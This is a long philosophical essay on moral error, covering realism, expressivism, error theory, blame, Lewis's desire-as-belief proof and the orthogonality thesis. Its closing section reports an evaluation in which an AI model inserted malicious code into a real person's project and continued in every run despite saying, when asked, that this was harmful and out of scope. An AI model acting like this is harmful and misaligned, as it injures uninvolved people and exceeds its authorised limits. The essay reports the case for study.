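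By Gauthier's argument, this designer has not made an efficiency error. Making him stronger does not make him more mistaken, though most people would think it makes his conduct worse. Gauthier recognised that his theory does not protect those who have nothing to offer in return, including animals.

He did argue that a fair bargain can't start from an advantage that one side gained by coercion, because the other side would have no reason to keep the bargain once the coercion stopped. This gives a slaveholder reason to worry if he wants willing workers, but not if his power is secure and he doesn't need them to be willing.

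Railton's theory handles this case better. His standard counts the staff's interests even if they are too weak to organise and unrest never comes, so the designer's policy is still wrong. As with the knave, though, the designer may have no reason to care. Gauthier tries to give everyone a reason to be moral, and as a result he cannot criticise people who are strong enough not to need morality.

### Why take efficient means at all?

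Gauthier's approach is appealing partly because it seems to need no special moral standard, only the uncontroversial idea that people should take efficient means to their ends. Christine Korsgaard, in "The Normativity of Instrumental Reason" (1997), argues that this idea is itself a claim about what people ought to do and needs an explanation as much as any moral claim.

One of her examples is Howard, a man in his thirties who needs a course of injections to live past fifty. He refuses because he has a horror of them. We may want to call Howard irrational, since he wants to live and is rejecting the means. But if a person's end is just whatever he wants most when he acts, then Howard's refusal shows that he wants to avoid injections more than he wants to live past fifty, and refusing is a good way to avoid them.

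On this view of ends, nobody could fail to take the means to an end, because any apparent failure would show that the person had a different end. Korsgaard argues that a rule nobody can break cannot guide anyone. To say that Howard has made a mistake, we have to say that living past fifty is still his end, and that he still has reason to pursue it, even while his fear is stronger. That is already a judgment about what he ought to pursue, so Korsgaard concludes that there can't be a requirement to take efficient means unless there are also norms about ends.

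This may explain why Hume's account doesn't cover errors like the planner's slow route. If the planner's end were whatever its behaviour achieved, the route past the loading dock could not be an error. We can call it an error because the agent also stores a goal, parcels per hour, and the route scores poorly against it. But the stored goal only provides a measure, and saying that the agent ought to score well on it is a further claim.

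A follower of Hume could drop that further claim. Calling the route inefficient would then mean only that another route scores higher by the agent's goal, and most agents care enough about their own goals to act on this. Railton similarly traces the force of instrumental reasons to the fact that people have ends that move them. But then efficiency has no more authority than Railton's moral standard. The designer's policy is efficient because it shelves more parcels, but it fails the moral standard because it neglects the interests of the people it injures. The designer cares only about efficiency, but this fact about him does not show that the moral standard is any less real.

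## Theories on which moral error is a different kind of error

The warehouse designer may be mistaken even if he knows all about the injuries and has chosen efficient means to his ends. Non-naturalist realists think he has missed a moral fact that no accident report could contain. Expressivists think moral judgements are more like desires than descriptions, so they need another account of how a moral judgement can be wrong. Error theorists think neither he nor his critics can be right, because there are no moral facts.

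### Moral truths found by reflection

Railton identified moral facts with natural facts about people's interests. Non-naturalists think moral facts are a further kind of fact that science cannot discover. G. E. Moore made this view famous in 1903, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* names Russ Shafer-Landau, David Enoch and Derek Parfit among its recent defenders. According to the encyclopedia's *Intuitionism in Ethics*, the classical version of the view also holds that basic moral truths are self-evident, which roughly means that someone who properly understands them needs no further evidence to be justified in believing them. Chudnoff, in *A Priorism in Moral Epistemology*, compares this kind of knowledge to knowing that 2 + 3 = 5, which nobody has to test by experiment.

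On this view, a moral error is a false belief, like the belief that the shelf can bear 400 kilograms, but people have to find it by thinking rather than by observation. Moore compared it to a mistake in arithmetic, in a passage quoted in Clarke-Doane's *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (2024). Someone who adds 5, 7 and 9 and gets 34 may have started by taking 5 + 7 to be 25. The last step is correct, since 25 + 9 is 34, so the person has to go back to the first step to find the mistake.

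The designer could find a moral mistake in much the same way. Suppose he reasons that the staff accepted the risks of the job, that a risk someone has accepted can't wrong them, and that the injuries therefore wrong nobody. The argument is valid, but he may notice that he would reject the second premise if a worker had taken the job because she had no other way to feed her children. He then has to give up the premise, and with it his argument for the conclusion, although he has learned nothing new about the warehouse.

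This method depends on his intuition about the desperate worker being reliable.

### The evolutionary challenge

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realists can't explain why moral intuitions would be reliable. Natural selection strongly influenced what people value. Parents who felt they ought to feed their children left more descendants than parents who didn't, and this would have happened whether or not parents really ought to feed their children. If humans had evolved more like lions, males might feel just as strongly that they ought to kill their rivals' offspring.

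Realists can say that evolution had nothing to do with moral truth, but then it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led us to true moral beliefs. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Realists can instead say that our ancestors survived partly because they could recognise moral truths. Street considers this bad science, because feeding one's children spreads one's genes whether or not it is right, so adding that it is right explains nothing more.

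The argument challenges our justification for our moral beliefs, but it does not show that they are false. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates this with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The trees may still be native to Australia, but you no longer have a good reason to think so.

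Joyce thinks the argument doesn't threaten arithmetic, even though evolution also shaped how people count. Imagine two of our ancestors behind some bushes, with one lion to the left and one to the right. The one who believes 1 + 1 = 2 stays hidden, while the one who believes 1 + 1 = 0 walks out and gets eaten. It seems we can't explain why the first belief was useful without assuming it was true, whereas we can explain why caring for children was useful without assuming it was right.

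Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, rejects this contrast between moral and mathematical beliefs. In the example of the lions behind the bushes, the relevant fact is that if there is exactly one lion on the left, exactly one on the right, and no lion in both places, then there are exactly two lions. Logicians can state this using only words like "some", "all" and "the same as", without referring to numbers. The explanation therefore depends on a fact about lions, not on the truth of "1 + 1 = 2", which is about numbers. If the evolutionary argument undermines moral beliefs, it also undermines mathematical ones.

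Clarke-Doane also doubts that it undermines either. One test of a belief is whether you would have given it up if it had been false. Basic moral beliefs may fail this test, but so does the belief that atoms arranged in the shape of a chair make up a chair, and people don't give up that belief as a result. Another test is whether you could easily have believed something false. If evolution made it almost inevitable that humans would think pain is bad, we could not easily have believed otherwise. Philosophers also widely assume that basic moral truths could not have been different, so if pain is bad, our belief could not easily have been false. A moral belief therefore does better on this test the more firmly evolution fixed it.

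But this defence begins by supposing that pain is bad. If evolution had fixed the beliefs of the lion-like people just as firmly, they could suppose that killing their rivals' offspring is right and conclude that they could not easily have been wrong. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, offers a defence with a similar limitation. He argues that if pleasure is usually good, evolution led us roughly to the truth by making us value what we enjoy. If it isn't, realists have to admit that we were badly wrong, whether or not they accept Street's argument. These defences may entitle people to keep trusting their intuitions, but they don't help people discover that their intuitions are bad.

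Evolutionary arguments can help with this if they target only some values. Dale and Saad describe such arguments against egoism, the desire for retribution, and favouring our own species. The designer might similarly learn that he discounts the night staff's injuries because humans evolved to favour their own group. This would give him a reason to reconsider, as long as he still had other values to judge by. An argument against all values would leave him with none to use. Dale and Saad, who discuss which values to give AI systems, point out that such an argument would even undermine an instruction to follow the true moral theory, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgement.

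The comparison with mathematics fails in another way. Euclid's parallel postulate implies that exactly one parallel to a given line passes through any point not on that line. Mathematicians accept this in one geometry and reject it in others, and all of these geometries are legitimate as pure mathematics. In his 2024 précis, Clarke-Doane argues that questions about what to do, unlike these, demand a single answer because they are not questions about facts. If one moral system requires careful driving and another doesn't, the designer still has to decide how fast the robots will go on Monday, and would have to however many moral facts there were.

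### How an attitude can be mistaken

Expressivists hold something like this about moral judgements in general. On their view, to judge that stealing is wrong is to disapprove of it, or to have some other attitude that moves people to act. But it seems that attitudes, like the shopper's list in Anscombe's example, can't be mistaken.

The philosopher Simon Blackburn tries to keep ordinary talk of moral truth and error without assuming moral facts, a project he calls quasi-realism. Part of this is easy if "it is true that stealing is wrong" means only "stealing is wrong", because calling the designer's judgement false is then just disagreeing with it. But people also doubt their own judgements, and they can't do so by disagreeing with what they currently think.

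Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, gives the example of Ava, who has written a term paper arguing that eating meat is wrong. She is confident but admits that she might be mistaken, because she knows that many clever people disagree. On Blackburn's account in *Ruling Passions* (1998), her doubt is the worry that she would change her mind if she improved in information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. She admires these qualities and knows that people who lack them form bad opinions, and it would be "unpardonably smug" to think that this could never happen to her. To look for an error, she has to try to improve in these respects and see whether she still thinks eating meat is wrong, relying on some of her attitudes while she examines others.

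It matters when the believer has to endorse the improvements. *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (Ridge, 2015) distinguishes changes that a person would endorse now, at the end of the whole series, or at the moment of each change. Suppose the warehouse designer respects information but thinks sympathy clouds people's judgement. Reading the workers' case histories might teach him to value sympathy, and a week spent with injured workers might then change his mind about the policy. He would not now endorse spending that week with them, but he would endorse each step when he came to it. Ridge prefers to require endorsement at the moment of each change, because the believer has no rational way to abandon a belief that survives every such series.

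### Egan's argument

Egan (2007), in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, argued that Blackburn's account works for ordinary doubts but not for the most serious kind. With Ridge's reading of stability, and with Ava as the example, the argument runs as follows:

1. A moral belief is stable if no series of changes that the believer would endorse as improvements would lead them to give it up.
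2. A person is fundamentally mistaken if one of their moral beliefs is both stable and false.
3. Ava can think this of someone else. Gibbard's perfectly coherent Caligula approves of torture, and no change that he would endorse would lead him to stop. Ava disagrees with him, so she calls his belief false.
4. On Blackburn's account, when Ava thinks that a belief of her own might be false, she is thinking that she might give it up after changes that she endorses.
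5. If the belief is stable, no such changes would lead her to give it up.
6. So she can't coherently think that a belief of hers is both stable and false.
7. She therefore has a guarantee against fundamental error that she can't extend to others.

Ava has this guarantee before she has examined any of her beliefs, which looks like the smugness that Blackburn wanted to avoid. Ridge notes that any other expressivist can claim the same guarantee. Caligula could therefore say that he has it and Ava does not.

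### Replies to Egan

Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had confused changes that are improvements with changes that the believer would regard as improvements. Ava's belief might survive every change she would regard as an improvement but not survive one that really is. The distinction is sound, but Sebastian Köhler objected that Blackburn had not said what state of mind Ava is in when she thinks this could be true of her own belief. For an expressivist, judging that a change really is an improvement means approving of it, and the changes Ava approves of are the ones she regards as improvements. Blackburn also said that replacing a false belief with a true one is always an improvement. Beddor objects that this makes the account circular, because it explains error in terms of improvement and improvement in terms of avoiding error.

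Ridge's solution depends on the difference between "would" and "could". Ava can think that her belief is stable, meaning that it would survive every improvement, and still admit that it could fail to, since she isn't certain. She can therefore admit that it might be mistaken. She would have to rule out a mistake only if she were certain that the belief was stable, and Ridge thinks the smugness would then lie in her certainty, not in expressivism.

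*Fallibility without Facts* (Gamester 2021) shows that, on Ridge's account, Ava still can't think of her own belief as stable and mistaken at once, although she can think this of Caligula's. Every possibility in which her belief is mistaken is one in which it is also unstable. Similarly, it makes sense to think that a pen would fall if dropped but could fail to fall, but not that it could do both at once.

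Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, agrees that expressivists can't avoid this asymmetry but thinks they can accept it. Ava can still doubt every one of her moral beliefs, including her firmest, because she doesn't know which of them are stable. She can also think that other people are better at moral inquiry. She only has to believe that, if she is wrong, some series of changes she would endorse could correct her. Bex-Priestley considers this an advantage, because a realist has to explain why our moral faculties should be any better than Caligula's, while an expressivist can't coherently think that she has no way of reaching the moral truth.

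But any agent could reassure itself this way, including a reflectively stable one that had lost its concern for injuries. Bex-Priestley would say that such an agent is wrong, as he says of Caligula, but the agent would have no way to find this out.

Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, treats smugness as a vice in moral conversation, so what matters is whether people show the humility they expect of others. According to Gamester, Lenman sees no point in calling distant aliens wrong if we don't have to live with them. Gamester asks what we should say if the aliens come to Earth.

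Gamester's own solution is to limit the asymmetry. If Caligula is less informed and less sensitive than Ava, she has a reason to trust her outlook over his that doesn't depend on its being hers. But suppose her friend Ben is no worse than she is by her own standards, and no improvement would change her opposition to eating meat or his support for it. Gamester says there is then no definite answer to whether eating meat is wrong. Neither of them is definitely mistaken, so neither has a special immunity to error. More precisely, the outlooks that count are those Ava would consider reasonable after improving, because her present view of who is reasonable may also be wrong.

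This removes the arbitrary preference for oneself, but it still depends on one's own standards. If Caligula admires ruthlessness, he can judge Ava's outlook unreasonable, just as she judges his.

Beddor abandons Blackburn's account of doubt and holds that when Ava says she might be mistaken, she is expressing less than complete confidence, just as she would be if she said it might rain. Suppose she would be 95% confident that eating meat is wrong if she learned that her belief would survive every improvement. The other 5% is her doubt that a stable belief is true, and that doubt is coherent. This answers Egan's argument as long as expressivists can explain what it is to be 95% confident in an attitude.

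Strength of disapproval alone can't capture both how wrong someone thinks an act is and how confident they are, because someone can be almost certain that an act is slightly wrong or half convinced that it is terrible. Beddor builds on an idea from Andrew Sepielli, which separates how severely a person would blame someone for an act from how strongly the person favours blaming them. Someone who strongly favours mild blame is confident that the act is slightly wrong. This may explain what Ava's doubt is, but it gives her no way to investigate the remaining 5%, because she has already supposed that her view would survive every improvement she could make.

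### If no moral claim is true

J. L. Mackie's *Ethics* (1977) denied that there are objective values for Ava to discover. His error theory, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Error theory and fictionalism* explains, treats moral judgements as beliefs that can be true or false. Mackie thought that these beliefs all assume objective values, so he concluded that all positive moral claims are false, including both the claim that the designer acts wrongly and the claim that he has a moral right to do as he does. An error theorist can say that injuring workers is not wrong without implying that morality permits it, just as someone can deny that the stars forbid a journey without implying that they recommend it.

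One of Mackie's arguments against moral facts starts from the variety of moral codes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did not conclude directly from disagreement that there are no moral facts, since scientists disagree too. He thought scientific disagreement comes from inadequate evidence, while moral codes differ because people live in different ways. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett later offered the same kind of explanation for why certain kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. Many settlers in the South came from herding societies, where a reputation for violent retaliation helped protect a man's cattle. Realists can reply that some moral disagreement comes from self-interest, prejudice or too little reflection. Parfit thought it was too early to give up hope of agreement, because people have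 not been doing secular moral philosophy for very long.

*Ethics Without Errors* (Dines 2023) sets out Joyce's two-step argument for an error theory. The first step is to identify an assumption that a way of talking can't do without, and the second is to show that nothing in the world fits it. For example, some Polynesian cultures call a thing *tapu* if it has a kind of pollution that spreads by contact and that rituals can remove. If nothing has such a pollution, nothing is tapu. But people can make a false assumption about a thing and still be talking about something real, as they did when they thought that water was an element.

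Joyce thinks that morality requires obligations to give people reasons to act regardless of what they want, and that no such reasons exist. Railton gives up this requirement, since he allows that Hume's knave may have no reason to care that he acts unjustly. If Railton is right, he has corrected a mistake about morality, as chemists corrected one about water, but if Joyce is right, Railton has changed the subject, like someone who redefines witches as women who know about herbs.

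The error theory says that all positive moral claims are false. If it is true, a designer who comes to believe that his policy is wrong has replaced one false belief with another. Making his moral beliefs more coherent would not help, because even a perfectly coherent set would contain no true positive claims. He could correct his moral error only by giving up such beliefs. He could still be wrong about the accident figures or choose inefficient means. He could also come to hate seeing people hurt, but that would be a change in him rather than the discovery of a moral fact.

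Error theorists disagree about what people should do with moral talk. Svoboda (2015), in *Why Moral Error Theorists Should Become Revisionary Moral Expressivists*, lists three existing proposals. Richard Garner would abolish it, Joyce would keep it as a useful fiction, and Jonas Olson would leave it unchanged. Svoboda would have people use moral language to express attitudes, which can't be false because they aren't claims. His proposal would bring back the expressivists' problem of explaining how such an attitude can be mistaken.

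Dines thinks these practical questions reveal a fault in the theory. If every moral claim is false, taking an ethical point of view must be in some sense illegitimate, but Dines argues that people can't do without one. An error theorist could answer that a belief people can't do without may still be false. The objection is stronger if "ethical" covers any view about how to live, because someone deciding whether to abolish morality would already be taking such a view. Dines finds it more plausible that only parts of morality are in error. For example, a utilitarian might think that all talk of moral rights is mistaken but that some acts really are better than others. There would then still be moral truths to discover, and giving up belief in rights would bring people closer to them.

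### Poison, sugar and blame

Ordinary judgements about blame seem to support a distinction between moral and factual error. Suppose a host spoons white powder into a guest's coffee, and the guest dies. If the host thought the powder was sugar, and had no reason to suspect otherwise, most people would not blame her. If she knew it was poison, most people would blame her, even if she sincerely believed it was permissible to poison guests who insult her family.

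Gideon Rosen argued in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) that both hosts may be blameless. We can blame someone for acting out of ignorance only if we can blame them for being ignorant, for example because they ignored a label on the jar. Rosen applies the same rule to moral ignorance. One of his examples is a slaveholder in the ancient Near East, where people took slavery for granted. The slaveholder acts terribly, but if he has thought about morality as carefully as anyone could expect, Rosen thinks it is unfair to blame him for not seeing that slavery is wrong.

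This leads to another regress. Suppose the second host believes poisoning is permissible because she once refused to listen to a friend who disagreed. We can blame her for the belief only if we can blame her for refusing to listen. If she saw nothing wrong with refusing, we need an earlier fault to explain that, and so on. On Rosen's view, the blame has to start with something she did knowing it was wrong. In later work, he concludes that we can rarely be confident that anyone is to blame, because it is hard to know whether a wrongdoer's history contains such an act.

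In *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011), Elizabeth Harman rejects Rosen's rule for moral ignorance. She thinks people can be to blame for a false moral belief even if they did nothing wrong in forming it. One of her examples is Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its business. Max knows his victims want to live, and he kills them anyway. His sincerity doesn't excuse this lack of concern, because the sincerity is itself part of what is wrong with him. By contrast, the host who thought the powder was sugar may have cared about her guest as much as anyone could.

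Harman's account explains the difference between the two hosts better than Rosen's does, but it is harder to accept in the case of the slaveholder, whose whole society taught him not to care. Harman can say that he is to blame for caring so little about his slaves, while Rosen can ask what he could reasonably have done about it.

In *Running Risks Morally* (2014), Brian Weatherson makes a related argument against the view, held by some philosophers, that people should treat moral risk like factual risk. If there is a 10% chance that a powder is poison, a host should leave it out of her guest's coffee. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that eating meat is seriously wrong should perhaps eat something else. Weatherson denies that the cases are alike. The host avoids the powder because she cares about her guest. The diner may already know everything about how the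 animal lived and died, so the only remaining risk is that eating it is wrong. To be moved by that risk, the diner has to care about avoiding wrongdoing as such, and Weatherson thinks good people care about things like other people's welfare instead.

That describes people who already care about the right things. Someone who has learned to disregard the night staff has no concern for them to make him cautious. His only motive for listening when they complain may be a wish to avoid wrongdoing, whatever wrongdoing turns out to be.

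Even if moral ignorance never excuses and factual ignorance often does, it doesn't follow that the two errors differ in nature. Two hosts can have the same false belief about a powder, yet the one who ignored a warning label is more to blame than the one whose supplier mislabelled the jar. A non-naturalist can therefore agree with Harman that a morally ignorant host is to blame and still say that her error is a false belief, which she could correct by reflection. Rosen's view, if right, wouldn't show that the errors are of the same kind either, since duress can also excuse people and isn't an error.

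Blame is therefore a poor guide to what kind of error someone has made, or to how they could find it. A chemist could correct the first host by testing the powder, but not the second, who already knows what the test would show.

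## Whether recognising a moral error changes the goal

Suppose the warehouse agent correctly concludes that it is wrong to injure people for twelve extra parcels an hour. It now has a true belief about its own goal. But its utility function counts only parcels, and the new belief doesn't change how many it expects to shelve, so driving fast still scores 130 and driving carefully 118.

An agent that treated "parcels per hour" as a fallible description of what is right would correct the description. It is harder to say whether a moral belief could change anything in an agent that was not already trying to do what is right.

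### Hume and the amoralist

Hume thought that no belief could change a person's goals by itself. On his view, someone who believes that a bridge is about to collapse gets off it only because he also wants not to fall. In *Desire as belief*, Lewis (1988) states the general claim that people are disposed to do what they believe will serve their desires, and that without desires nothing would move them to do one thing rather than another. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, defends a strong version, on which nobody acts without a desire. If this is right, a manager who drops a policy because she has come to think it wrong must already have wanted to avoid wrongdoing, or wanted something else that the belief was relevant to, such as her friends' respect.

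Moral judgements can look like an exception. It would be odd for someone to say sincerely that he ought to help a stranger but feel no inclination to do it. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* sets out a strong version of internalism, which holds that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something necessarily has a reason or some motivation to do it. Externalists deny this. They think most people care about morality, but that this is a separate fact about them and doesn't follow from their moral judgements.

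The test case is the amoralist, who understands morality but doesn't care about it. He might write excellent papers on ethics and give his friends good moral advice. Externalists accept that he makes moral judgements without being motivated by them. Strong internalists usually accept that such people exist but deny that they make moral judgements. They say he may use "wrong" in what R. M. Hare called an inverted-commas sense, to mean roughly what other people call wrong, or may lack real competence with the word. Other internalists claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. The dispute is still open. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 41% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards internalism and 45% externalism.

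Both sides can describe the warehouse agent, and the robots move at the same speed under either description. An externalist would say that the agent knows its goal is wrong and doesn't care, while a strong internalist would say that it has not really judged its goal to be wrong.

Strong internalism also doesn't imply that a sincere judgement would change the goal, because the judgement may provide some motivation but not enough. Suppose it made careful driving as attractive to the agent as five extra parcels an hour. Careful driving would then score 123, and the agent would still choose the option that scores 130.

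### Lewis's proof

Moral belief and desire would be most closely connected if a desire were a belief that something is good. Lewis tried to show that this is impossible for an agent that learns from evidence.

Let C(X) be the probability that the agent gives to X, and V(A) how much it wants A to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Write Å for the proposition that A is good. The thesis that Lewis attacks, which he calls Desire-as-Belief, is that for any rational agent

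V(A) = C(Å)

Lewis uses Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which V(A) measures how welcome the news that A is true would be. Hájek and Pettit (2004) explain in *Desire Beyond Belief* that the proof compares how new evidence affects the two sides of the equation.

Take A to be "the robots drive carefully today" and E to be "the aisles are crowded". Let x be the agent's probability for E. A blurred camera image might raise or lower x without making the agent certain. When that happens, Jeffrey's rule for updating leaves every probability conditional on E, or on not-E, as it was. The proof then runs as follows:

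1. The agent's belief that careful driving is good is an average over the two cases: C(Å) = C(Å | E)x + C(Å | not-E)(1 − x). As x changes, this follows a straight line.
2. The value of careful driving is also an average, but with different weights: V(A) = V(A and E) × C(E | A) + V(A and not-E) × C(not-E | A).
3. The image doesn't affect V(A and E) or V(A and not-E), since it bears only on whether the aisles are crowded.
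4. The weights do change. By Bayes' rule, C(E | A) = C(A | E)x / [C(A | E)x + C(A | not-E)(1 − x)].
5. V(A) is therefore one linear function of x divided by another, which is usually a curve.
6. Except in special cases, such as when E has no bearing on A, a line and a curve of this kind meet at two points at most. If the equation holds before the agent sees the image, some possible image will break it.

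Suppose the agent drives carefully 80% of the time when the aisles are crowded and 20% of the time when they aren't. It thinks careful driving is 90% likely to be good in a crowd and 40% likely otherwise, and the values match these figures whenever it is certain about the crowd:

| Probability that the aisles are crowded | Belief that careful driving is good, C(Å) | Desire for careful driving, V(A) |
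|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The columns differ in the middle rows because news that the robots are driving carefully would suggest that the aisles are crowded, which is when careful driving is worth most. V(A) includes this effect and C(Å) does not.

Lewis gave a shorter argument in a 1996 sequel. If the equation holds whatever the agent learns, it must still hold after the agent learns that A is true. Learning this should leave V(A) unchanged, but it changes C(Å) to C(Å | A). The two probabilities must therefore always be equal, so whether the robots drive carefully can never be evidence about whether careful driving is good. But ordinary evidence can make the two probabilities differ. Suppose the agent thinks careful driving is 60% likely to be good whether or not it happens, and that both cases are equally likely.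 It then learns something that raises the figure to 80% only for the case in which the robots drive fast. C(Å) rises to 70%, while C(Å | A) stays at 60%.

### Replies to Lewis

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, object that Lewis's argument assumes that learning A leaves the value of A unchanged, which is inconsistent with the decision theory he was using. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, also calls the argument unsound, and says that principles Lewis accepted can be used to refute one of its essential assumptions.

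Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest avoiding the proof's conclusion by using causal decision theory, which weights outcomes by what an action would bring about instead of what it is a sign of. This works in the warehouse example because careful driving doesn't cause crowds. When a crowd is 50% likely, careful driving is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65, exactly the agent's degree of belief that it is good. Lewis himself preferred causal decision theory for deciding what to do, but he thought Jeffrey's theory was the right measure of how desirable something is, and the thesis is about desire. Byrne and Hájek also suggest that the proof may apply only to extremely idealised agents.

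Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, changes the equation instead. He thinks the strength of a rational person's desire for a thing matches its expected goodness, not her confidence that it is good. The two can differ even without new evidence. An agent might be 90% sure that preventing a bruise is good and 90% sure that preventing a death is good, but it should want to prevent the death much more. Broome's version is consistent with decision theory, and he thinks Humeans and their opponents should both accept it, so it can't settle their dispute. It relates the strength of a desire to a belief about goodness without implying that the belief could produce the desire.

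Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's results but point out that he assumes Å is the same proposition whatever the agent believes and wants. If what counts as good depends partly on the agent's state of mind, then Å can change when the evidence changes, and the two sides can stay equal. Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy, because we would then not be entitled to read Å as "A is objectively good". Hájek and Pettit answer that several respectable theories of "good" and "right" do make it depend on the agent in this way. This may be enough to answer Hume, but it is little use for correcting a goal, because if "good" in the warehouse agent's beliefs varied with its state of mind, fast driving might count as good.

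The philosopher Graham Oddie thought that Lewis's result, if sound, would come close to showing that realism about value is absurd, though he argued that it wasn't sound. Hájek and Pettit rightly disagree with him about how much it would prove. Even if the equation failed, a moral belief could still produce some desire whose strength doesn't exactly match that of the belief.

### Intelligence without moral motives

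Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which concerns a similar gap, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows for minor exceptions, since a very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which agents are possible, and it doesn't imply that any particular combination of intelligence and goal would be easy to build.

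Hume's view supports Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, because it implies that nothing an agent learned could give it a new final goal. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. It might even be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs or desires. Bostrom argues similarly about moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them. An agent could be a superb planner and still lack whatever faculty full understanding requires.

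This defence is secure partly because Bostrom defines intelligence so narrowly. Railton suggests that the faculties Bostrom separates could still tend to develop together. He cites evidence about cognitive deficits in psychopaths, and thinks it may be hard to remove a system's sensitivity to moral considerations without damaging its other abilities. Dung replies that this misses the question of motivation, since a superintelligence might judge better than anyone what it ought to do and still have no motive to do it. It could reconsider its goal, as Müller and Cannon expect, but goal preservation would normally give it a reason to keep the goal.

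Dung's reply assumes that only an agent's existing goals can motivate it, which an internalist would deny. He therefore considers Häggström's 2018 argument that if a superintelligence could know objective moral truths, internalism would guarantee that they motivated it. Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what a clever machine will do. A machine might say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Strong internalists can accept this possibility and would conclude only that the machine had not made a sincere moral judgement.

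Dung also points out that reinforcement learning, which developers use to train current systems, can make a system good at maximising almost any reward, including a badly chosen one. The reward and the skill therefore seem to be independent. He leaves open whether this would hold for the much broader abilities of a superintelligence.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI able to edit itself will fix whatever it currently counts as a flaw. A serial killer who becomes cleverer and more disciplined is probably just more dangerous. Some people become kinder as they reflect, but they started with kind impulses strong enough to prevail. An AI that doesn't care about human welfare probably doesn't want to care about it either, so it wouldn't count its indifference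 as a flaw.

Self-correction could also remove something good. In the supplement's example, an AI that starts out with something like human curiosity might replace it with a more efficient calculation of the value of new information. Similarly, the warehouse agent could notice that a leftover habit of slowing down near people reduces its output by four parcels an hour, and delete the habit as a bug.

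### Would a mind that finds mathematical truths find moral ones?

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the moral realist case against this view. An AI capable of taking over the world would have to know mathematics, and presumably also that there can't be a married bachelor. Nobody discovers such truths by looking at physical objects. If the AI's general reasoning can find them, the essay argues, it should find moral truths too, and a fully rational AI would then act on them. The essay also argues that being able to imagine a brilliant machine that only wants paperclips doesn't show that a superintelligence would be like that, since we can also imagine a brilliant creationist and would still expect a superintelligence to accept evolution. It puts the probability of moral realism at about 85% and that of the orthogonality thesis at about 50%.

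The comparison with mathematics makes it plausible that an agent could discover moral truths, if there are any. It doesn't support the further claim that discovering them would change the agent's goals. An agent that learns that 37 × 48 is 1,776 will use the result only if it has a use for it, such as counting the parcels on 37 shelves that hold 48 each. Learning a moral truth could likewise leave the agent's goals unchanged.

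The essay supports the second step with Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, the model for Street's Hortense. It argues that a fully rational person would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and would start to care. Bostrom is willing to grant that the man is irrational, and claims only that he could still be excellent at planning. The essay replies that planning is one part of a general ability to reason, so we shouldn't expect an AI to have that part alone, just as we shouldn't expect one to reason well about everything except black holes. This is a reasonable guess about how minds develop, but it doesn't explain why the conclusion of an agent's reasoning would motivate it.

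Human experience gives mixed evidence. The essay observes that people have overcome some of their evolved desires by reflecting on them. One commenter replied that knowledge improves people who already have moral goals. A child who learns that stealing hurts someone may stop, while a psychopath who learns it will not. In response to the example of clever psychopaths, the essay argues that the case for caring about others is difficult, and that most humans are weak-willed and fail to do what they have most reason to do. It predicts that fully rational AIs would not have this weakness.

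### A model that called its attack harmful

Current models are not fully rational, and one well-documented case shows a gap between judgement and action. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. AISI (2026) reported that this caused no real-world harm.

To find out why the model did it, Järviniemi and colleagues returned to the point just before it submitted the code. To the summary the model was using as its memory of the task, they added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation.

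After about four of the additions, the model said more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. With all 16 in place, it still continued the attack in every one of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would do harm. The result depended somewhat on the wording, since only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when the question was whether the maintainer was real.

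Mythos 5's answers do not show that it is an amoralist, because the researchers asked about harm and scope, and someone can know that an act will hurt a person and break the rules without judging it morally wrong. Even if the answers expressed a moral judgement, the model may not have made that judgement while it was working. Only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The researchers suggest that the model's safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

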